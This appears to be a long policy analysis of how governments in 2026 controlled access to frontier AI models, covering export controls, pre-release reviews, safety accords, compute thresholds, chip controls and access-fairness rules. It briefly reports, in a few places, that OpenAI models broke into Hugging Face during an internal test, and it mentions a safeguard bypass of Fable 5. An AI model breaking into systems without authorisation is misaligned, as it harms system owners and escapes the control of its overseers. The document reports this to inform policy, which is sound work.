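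The procedural complaint is hard to answer, because Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release and still received the order three days after launch. The order also fitted the danger poorly. Anyone could have used the bypass, but the order barred only foreigners from using the model. Americans, including criminals, lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

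The government had some reason to single out foreigners, because foreign intelligence services are among the most capable attackers. However, those services can usually get around such a ban.

On June 26, the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help government evaluators, and supply computing for their tests. The company described some of this as an extension of nearly two years of joint testing. But it announced the pledges on the day the controls ended, so outsiders can't tell how freely it made them.

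### The request to OpenAI

The government instead asked OpenAI to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6, before launch, so no customer lost a product already in use. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to what it called a small group of trusted partners.

The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved these partners. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. Both accounts may describe the same process, but approval implies more government control than notification.

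*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's review went through CAISI and involved the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during the talks.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
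| Government's action | Order, three days after launch | Request, before launch |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody at first; some US organizations got Mythos 5 from June 26 | A small group of partners |
| Public access | Returned July 1, after 19 days | Began July 9, after 13 days |
| Known change to safeguards | A new classifier against the reported bypass | "Many changes", which OpenAI did not list |

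OpenAI did not think GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the company's most serious danger threshold for hacking. In tests on two browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the delay as the quickest route to wide release but said it opposed making such a process permanent.

### Gold Eagle and the partner lists

On July 14, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. According to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments run it with companies that volunteer. The June order had called for such a body to find and verify flaws, keep organizations from duplicating searches, and help distribute repairs. This could help because a head start is of little use if repairs reach users late.

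Three days later, CNBC reported that the administration had also begun to dictate which organizations could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, one of them expected Gold Eagle to approve the partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary.

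The order's text supports part of each account. It gives the clearinghouse no role in choosing customers, but it separately invites developers to work with the government to choose trusted partners. Developers can legally refuse that invitation, though the June shutdown gave them a reason to accept.

The companies still choose many of their own customers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Daybreak both take applications directly from security teams. Governments seem most likely to influence the earliest access, before a model goes on sale. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted-partner program as among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

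Sacks, who had criticized Anthropic for moving too fast in June, now worried that the government was slowing American companies down. After the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," and argued that other countries would not follow American restrictions. The two positions are compatible, but together they show how little agreement there was about how long a dangerous model should be delayed.

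### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to work out the details of the review. On August 4, they presented a framework at the White House, and the companies that attended agreed to it. The administration said it had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still unpublished.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the rulebook based on press reports and people familiar with the discussions. The rulebook reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers would submit models nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access records, and the developer's employees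 would have limited access.

A model can cause harm before it is sold, and limiting employees' access would address that danger in a way that reviewing sales does not. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before the public could buy them. But a company barred from using its own new model for a month has a reason to avoid the voluntary review, particularly if the model would speed up its research.

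Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan notes that this spares their developers some regulatory obstacles, but it also means the framework doesn't cover the Chinese models that most worry US officials. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government has approved them. Neither effect is certain, since buyers might care more about keeping their own copy of a model than about a government review they can't read.

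The secrecy drew criticism from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling". Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favors light regulation, saw a "de facto licensing regime" forming in secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. On September 9, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the rulebook.

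There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could tune a model to a published test, and foreign governments could learn from it which abilities the NSA can detect. These reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the names of the responsible officials.

The secrecy also makes the later flagship launches hard to interpret. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organizations first and planned to open it to paying customers within days. This order resembles the government's framework, but also OpenAI's earlier staged releases. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 went on general sale. A launch alone doesn't show whether the NSA designated a model, how long officials had it, or what they found.

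### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that it includes protections against models getting into systems without permission, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

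The accord mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the administration's task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents, including rogue behavior by their models.

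The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on December 3. Each company must now form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set January dates for board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

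Auditors could give a government better evidence than a verbal description of a bypass. But the companies will hire the auditors, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed may hesitate to recommend delaying a profitable model. The accord does have one advantage over the August framework, which is that its audits could cover developers of open-weight models, such as Meta and Nvidia, whose models apparently fall outside the government's review.

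### Four legal tools

The American events of 2026 involved two legal tools, voluntary review and export controls. A government could also require a license before release, or allow release and impose duties on companies afterwards.

| | Voluntary review | Export control | License before release | Duties after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer, on whether to take part; the NSA, on which models qualify | Commerce Department | A regulator | The developer first, then a regulator if something goes wrong |
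| Evidence | Classified hacking tests | Whatever officials consider sufficient | Tests that the law requires | The developer's tests, incident reports and official investigations |
| Notice and appeal | Up to 30 days; no enforceable rights | Possibly none; limited court review | Known in advance; appeal if the law provides one | Known in advance; usually a hearing and a court |
| Foreign buyers | Depends on the chosen partners | Officials can exclude them by nationality | Same access as others, unless the law separates them | Same access as others |
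| Open weights | Apparently left out | Generally exempt once published | Regulator can stop publication but not recall copies | Regulator can punish the developer but not recall copies |

A voluntary review can become practically compulsory if the government can impose something harsher. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million a day from a new model, so a review that delays the launch by 10 days would cost it $500 million. A later suspension would cost $2 billion in lost sales and departing customers. The review is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a suspension by more than 25 percentage points. If the developer can do most of its launch preparation during the review, the delay shrinks to two days and the threshold falls to 5 points. After June, a developer could easily believe that a review would reduce the risk by that much.

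Officials can impose export controls quickly, which is useful if they discover a serious danger. The controls are also hard to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the Commerce Department's controls, exempts decisions under it from most ordinary court review, although a company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The controls are weakest for releases that are hardest to reverse, because US export regulations generally exempt software that has already been published for everyone.

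Licensing gives developers more notice and applies one standard to all of them. It also imposes costs that large companies can pay more easily. If an application cost $20 million, Anthropic could cover it with less than three hours of its third-quarter revenue. A company with Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million would need about ten weeks of revenue. Lawmakers can exempt smaller developers, but they then have to decide which small developers could build something dangerous.

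Duties that apply after release interfere least with sales. They suit harms that a seller can detect and correct, such as fraud committed with a hosted model. They do little about a catastrophe that happens before anyone reports an incident, or about weights that thousands of people have already copied.

### Three proposals in Congress

None of the rules that American officials applied in 2026 came from a law written for frontier models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals for such a law would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December.

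| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Has one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for some harm to outsiders |

Only the MONITOR Act would require developers to get permission before releasing any advanced model. Under the other two, a developer could usually release a model unless the regulator intervened. The difference matters most when nobody can show that a model is either safe or dangerous. In that case, a licensing system keeps the model off the market, while a system based on intervention allows its release.

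Trahan argued in August that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The NSA has expertise in hacking that a new civilian office would struggle to match. But it has a use for undisclosed software flaws, which gives it an interest in getting powerful models before anyone else. A civilian regulator could ask the NSA for test results without giving it the final decision. Moving the decision to Commerce would not guarantee openness, since Commerce sent the June 12 letter.

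The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would cover a case like the Hugging Face break-in better than a customer's deliberate use of a model for an attack, so companies would pay for only part of the harm that selling models widely can cause. The bill would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

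### Europe, China and Britain

The European Union mainly imposes duties on developers. The rules in its AI Act have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and under the act's timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's AI Act requires all developers to give regulators and business customers certain information about their models. Developers of the most capable models, which the act describes as posing systemic risk, must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, but doesn't need its permission to sell the model.

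The European Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% would be about $2 billion. The developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-weight models from some documentation requirements, unless the models pose systemic risk. It applies to models sold in Europe wherever the developer is based, so European buyers get the same protections with an American model as with a French one. But it does not require developers to sell to them, so European customers could not use it to regain access to Fable 5 when the US government cut off foreign nationals in June.

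China requires some permission in advance, mostly to control content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the Chinese public a service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures prohibit content that threatens state power or national unity, along with discrimination, pornography and false information.

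A developer that uses a model only internally, or offers it only to foreigners, does not need to file under these measures. The measures give the state considerable control over what Chinese citizens can ask a chatbot, but they don't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights that help foreign attackers.

Britain has so far relied on testing by its AI Security Institute and on proposals for international agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These would not settle who may buy a model, but if countries shared the results of independent checks, a government deciding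 whether to admit a foreign model would need to trust its developer less.

### Does review reduce misuse?

Review gives a government the chance to find a danger before criminals do, and the 2026 reviews led Anthropic and OpenAI to make changes. Neither case is clear evidence that review prevented serious harm. Anthropic added a classifier, but weaker models could already do what the Fable 5 bypass allowed, and the new classifier blocks more ordinary programming work. OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 but did not describe the changes, so outsiders cannot judge their value.

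A government review can shorten defenders' head start. Suppose developers in China will have an open model that matches a new closed model five months after the closed one is ready. If trusted partners get the closed model immediately, they have five months to repair their software. If the government keeps it for 30 days first, they have four months, because the Chinese developers keep working during the review. The loss would be smaller if those developers depend on copying the new model's answers, because they can't start until someone sells them access. It would also be smaller if government testers passed on the flaws they found, which Gold Eagle should make easier.

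The more serious gap is that the August framework apparently covers only closed models. Review before release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are out. Including American open-weight developers would close part of the gap, but Chinese developers would have little reason to submit their models to the NSA.

### Who gains from secret criteria

When officials explain rules only in private, they favor the companies they invite. A company that attended the August meeting can plan its launch around the review, while a start-up that did not attend has to guess whether its model qualifies. Similarly, a customer such as a security firm may never learn why it was left off the trusted-partner list.

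Officials could also use their discretion to reward friends and punish critics. When Commerce sent the June letter, the administration had been fighting Anthropic over military use of Claude for months. No public evidence shows that the June order was retaliation. The government also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own. Without written criteria, nobody can check whether the government treated them differently because of their models or because of which companies they were.

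The review also gives the government an advantage. For up to 30 days, officials may have a powerful model that no outside customer can use and that the developer's own staff can use only in limited ways. Detailed access records would make abuse easier to discover if someone independent of those officials reads them. For now, competition between developers limits what any agency could gain from one month with one model. If one company pulled far ahead of the rest, a month of nearly exclusive access to its newest model would give a few officials much more power.

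## How governments can control who trains a model

A review before sale comes too late for some dangers and doesn't cover every developer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone could buy them, and a Chinese developer that publishes weights doesn't have to submit them to an American agency. A government could act earlier by controlling who may train a powerful model.

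Training is a practical place to apply controls because it depends on chips, which few companies make and which are much harder to copy than code or data. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for training, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A developer needs thousands of these chips working together, with enough electricity and cooling to run them for weeks or months.

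Sites of that size are hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the power capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia by measuring the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs, which also showed that some of the fans were turning.

### How much computing a training run needs

Developers and regulators measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate is:

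training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and California's after about 160 trillion.

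Analysts often count chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10^15 operations a second. A large training run might achieve 40% of that. The table assumes that 40% rate, 10,000 chips and an invented rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

| Training compute | Time on 10,000 H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3 days | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 29 days | $14 million |
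| 2.4 × 10^25 (the example) | 69 days | $33 million |
| 10^26 (California threshold) | 289 days | $139 million |

These figures cover one successful run. Failed experiments, staff and data can cost far more, but they don't count toward a limit on the final run.

### Chip export controls

Since 2022, the United States has required licenses to export its most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, with easy access for close allies and limits for other countries. It would also have controlled exports of the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule.

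In January 2026, the Commerce Department loosened its policy on chip sales to China. It began reviewing applications to sell chips comparable to Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Sellers had to have the chips independently tested in the United States and keep their sales to China below half of their American sales.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued against selling H200 chips to China. It calculated that three million of them would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes at about the same speed, so three million would provide about as much computing power as 37 data centers like Huawei's in Inner Mongolia.

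American permission was not enough to get chips into China. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays press reports that the Chinese government has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it was halting all sales to China.

Two days later, a stricter US rule took effect. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. The rule also makes it harder for a chip factory to show that an unapproved designer's chips fall outside the controls, and it covers data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies.

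Qualifying customers with American headquarters don't need the new licenses for those five countries. A Malaysian cloud company must apply for a license to buy chips that a qualifying American competitor in the same city can buy without one. The exemption makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also strengthens the American firms that already dominate cloud computing.

### What the controls have achieved

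The hardware gap between the United States and China is very large. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's Horinger site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

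The gap in chip production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they identify export controls as the main obstacle to catching up.

Memory chips are one of the tightest limits. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from almost three times Huawei's to nine times. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but produce only a ninth of the computing power.

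This evidence suggests that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment limit how much computing capacity China can build, but it doesn't show how much of the gap the controls caused. China's chip industry trailed before the controls began, and the Chinese government's own import restrictions now keep out some chips that the US would allow.

A large gap in chips has also produced a much smaller gap in models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests less than half a year after Mythos 5 was released. One reason may be that a single site can train a very large model, even if its owner can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers than an American rival. By the arithmetic above, at 40% efficiency, Horinger could pass California's threshold in about five weeks and Colossus 2 in under three days.

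Horinger would probably need longer than five weeks in practice. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented, and Chinese developers will probably prefer Western chips for the next few years when they can get them. Many have been renting them.

### Checking who rents the chips

Until recently, a company barred from buying chips could rent the same chips in another country. According to Parekh, the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came through data centers outside China, and these were vital to training Kimi K3. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, relays a *South China Morning Post* estimate that China's remote access amounted to one million H100s in 2026 and would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure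 is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger.

The November rule is meant to end this. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as bringing rules on remote use into line with rules on shipping chips. Existing data centers have 90 days to get a license. Parekh reports that Moonshot has already abandoned a planned $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia.

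To follow such a rule, a cloud provider has to know who its customers are and who owns them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a "Know Your Customer" system, like the identity checks that banks carry out, both to enforce its existing policies and to learn how companies evade them. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. Such a system could work in four steps:

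1. The provider verifies the customer's identity and ultimate owner.
2. It records how many chips the customer rents, for how long, and whether they can work together as one machine.
3. It reports rentals above a set size to the government.
4. It refuses or stops a rental if the customer lacks a required license.

The provider can do these checks using the size of the rental, without reading the customer's data. Finishing a training run of 10^25 operations in 90 days takes about 3,200 H100s. A university group that rents 50 chips for a month uses far less computing power, so it could be exempt from the checks.

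A determined customer can hide behind a front company or split its work among several providers. Splitting the work slows training, because the chips constantly exchange results and have to wait on slow connections between sites. Front companies are the more serious problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes hearings in early December at which members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the reported diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about it. If a manufacturer can lose track of its own chips, a cloud provider's customer records may also be unreliable.

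### Reporting above a threshold

Reporting rules let a government find out who is training a model, which it has to know before it can apply any stricter rule. They don't stop anyone from training one. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

American states have since filled part of the gap. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, closely followed the same approach.

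California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This protects small firms from paperwork, but a company like Z.ai, which had revenue of $105 million in 2025, would be exempt from them however dangerous its model was.

Developers also learn to get the same results from fewer operations, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold over time. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match the example model with 0.8 × 10^25 operations, which is below both thresholds.

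Tripling is close to the best-known estimate but far from certain. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Across that interval, the example model would need between 0.45 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^25 operations after one year. If halving took 14 months, the model would still be above the EU threshold.

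More recent evidence suggests that the problem already arises in practice. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judge in *Analyzing SB 27* that a new model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can probably beat larger models that are several months old.

If regulators lowered the computing threshold each year, they would cover more and more small developers, most of whose models would be far behind the frontier by then. A better approach is to use computing as a first filter and then test the models it catches. A dangerous gap would remain, because a very capable model could go untested if it needed too little computing to be caught.

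### A license to train

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before starting a large training run. It would have to describe the planned model, show that it could protect the weights from theft, and agree to tests during training. The regulator could stop the run if a test found a dangerous ability. Unlike the release license that the MONITOR Act would create, a training license would also cover models that the developer never intends to sell.

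Licensing once had industry support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful frontier models in 2023. The state laws now in force require much less than licensing would.

Licensing greatly increases the concentration of power. Suppose ten companies can afford a frontier training run, and the regulator licenses the four with the best security. Those four would probably be the largest, since strong security is expensive. The other six would lose the chance to compete and to gain experience from training. Customers would have fewer suppliers to turn to if one cut them off, and a company that refused a government's demands would have fewer allies.

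The regulator would also gain a powerful way to punish developers. The Defense Department's action against Anthropic threatened some of the company's sales, but a regulator that denied Anthropic a training license could stop it from building any new models. Published criteria, deadlines and a quick appeal would reduce the risk of such abuse, though a developer that wins an appeal after a year may already have fallen behind the leading developers.

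A high threshold limits these drawbacks at first. Few organizations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single training run, so requiring a license only above that level excludes almost nobody who could otherwise have competed.

### Limits on how fast capabilities may grow

A government could also let existing developers continue but limit how fast they advance. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act, whose discussion draft appeared on December 2, is the first federal bill to address this directly. The draft would let CAISI make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of development, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

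The draft would have government evaluators test models both before a company used them internally and before release. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, while most of the draft would take effect after 18 months. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor that states could build on.

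Inputs are easier to limit than capabilities because a regulator can count chips but must measure capabilities with imperfect tests. However, a limit on inputs can still allow fast progress. If a developer is only allowed to double its training compute each year, but its efficiency triples in the same year, the effect is the same as using six times as much compute.

On December 7, California state senator Josh Becker introduced a stricter bill, SB 27. From April 2027, it would impose two limits on developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations:

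- **Research cap:** A developer could use only a fixed percentage of its computing for frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
- **Waiting period:** After changing a frontier model's weights, a developer could sell the model but could not use it to speed up its own AI research until a set time had passed.

The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. The waiting period would weaken the strategy of keeping the best model in-house to build the next one, since outsiders could use a new model for research before its developer could. It would reduce one form of concentrated power but also slow progress.

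The research cap is intended to slow dangerous research, but it would also give companies a new reason to sell access widely. About 80% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to developing models, and the rest went to serving customers. Suppose California set the cap at 50% and spending were a fair measure of computing. If its total computing stayed the same, Anthropic would have to cut development by 38% and could use the freed chips to serve two and a half times as much customer demand. If it couldn't find enough customers, it would have to cut development further.

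Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors. They think it might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically", for safety research and stronger national rules. But they warn that models below 10^25 operations are exempt, so companies could do their research with smaller models. Independent checks of the companies' computing figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit the figures itself until then. A start-up could also use a new model for AI research during the waiting period, and the results might reach the model's developer.

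Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses SB 27 but would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, because officials might have applied it badly or too aggressively. Mowshowitz now considers that risk worth taking because AI may soon be able to improve itself. The case for the bill therefore depends heavily on that forecast. If rapid self-improvement is still many years away, the bill would impose heavy burdens before they were needed.

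### What training controls miss

Controls on training cannot affect weights that are already public. Adapting Kimi K3.1 Pro for hacking takes far less computing than Moonshot used to create it. Distillation similarly lets a follower reach a given ability with less training. Commey's point that restricting release delays only people who have no other route also applies to controls on training.

Closing one of those routes, distillation, could still slow followers down. Parekh reports that in October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if American companies stopped distillation completely. This was a guess by people with limited information about their rivals, but it was internal, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

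Training thresholds also don't count the computing that developers and customers use after training. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an agent may work for days. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The example model, which was trained on 20 trillion tokens, would therefore have used as much computing after training as during it once it had processed 60 trillion more. A developer running many research agents might reach that total quickly.

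Chip controls still have some effect on this computing because agents need chips to run, but a threshold for the training run has none. SB 27's research cap is designed to cover this computing by counting agents that do frontier research.

### Non-proliferation and open research

Supporters of non-proliferation, or keeping a dangerous technology from spreading, argue that one careless developer can undo everyone else's precautions. A company that sells hosted access can screen millions of customers, but once another company publishes equivalent weights, anyone who was turned away can use those instead. Stopping the second company from training its model could therefore prevent more misuse than years of account bans. Supporters sometimes compare chips to enriched uranium, a scarce material that inspectors can track.

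Controlling AI chips differs from controlling uranium in two ways. Hospitals, universities and film studios have ordinary uses for AI chips, so controls affect many people who pose no danger. And the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

Supporters of open research worry that training controls would leave a few companies in charge of both the technology and the evidence about its risks. Independent scientists sometimes have to train a model themselves to learn why it behaves as it does, and they can't do that through a hosted service. Controls also encourage excluded countries to build a separate industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. It suggests AI development could eventually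 center on China instead of the United States.

The two sides disagree least about very large training runs. Checking customers who rent thousands of chips would affect almost no academic research, and it would let governments learn who is training the most capable models. Export controls give American companies an advantage over foreign ones but leave competition among American companies mostly intact. Requiring a license to train a model is harder to justify because it could reduce that competition too.

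Licensing would also become more burdensome. If efficiency keeps tripling every year and rental prices stay the same, the example model's $33 million training run will cost about $1.2 million in three years. A government that still wanted to control models that capable would have to license university departments and small start-ups, and monitor far more rentals than the few large ones it could track today.

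## Fair access rules for restricted models

The gatekeeper who decides who gets a restricted model can abuse that power even when the restriction is justified. Several rules could reduce this danger without giving the model to everyone. Some govern how the gatekeeper treats applicants, and others limit how long a restriction lasts or give other institutions enough access to check the gatekeeper's decisions.

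### Criteria, reasons and appeals

Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). If the company had published its criteria, applicants would have known what to prove, and outsiders could have checked its decisions against them. Kembery and colleagues also want companies to publish the conditions under which they would widen access, withdraw it or refuse to release a model.

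Academic access programs show that eligibility criteria alone don't ensure that researchers can use a model. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that offer researchers frontier AI. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not say how long access would last. In eight or nine, it was unclear whether winners could use the model as intended without further approval from their university.

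The rules could also require gatekeepers to explain each refusal, as US lenders already must when they deny credit. The main difficulty, according to *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), is that a full explanation can help an adversary probe the policy. But an applicant who learns only one of three reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. One solution is to tell applicants about every problem with their paperwork or security, but show evidence of suspected misuse only to an independent reviewer.

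That reviewer could also hear appeals. The EU's Digital Services Act is a partial precedent. It lets people take an account suspension to an outside dispute body, but the body's decision doesn't bind the platform. For a restricted model, the decision would have to be binding and quick, because an appeal decided after the restriction ends is useless.

### Equal terms for competitors

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell security products, so some firms that apply for their restricted models are also their competitors. Suppose a security firm would pay $200,000 a year for access and cost the seller $30,000 to serve. The seller gives up $170,000 by refusing it. But if the firm's customers then switch to the seller's own product and bring in $250,000 of profit, the seller ends up $80,000 better off.

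Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this incentive mathematically. It grows with the profit on the seller's own product and shrinks if refused customers can easily find another supplier. Besanson would require a dominant provider that restricts a model to meet three conditions:

1. Publish the reason for the restriction before enforcing it.
2. Accept an audit of its partner list, which must include everyone with a comparable legitimate need.
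3. Publish the technical conditions for wider release and review them regularly.

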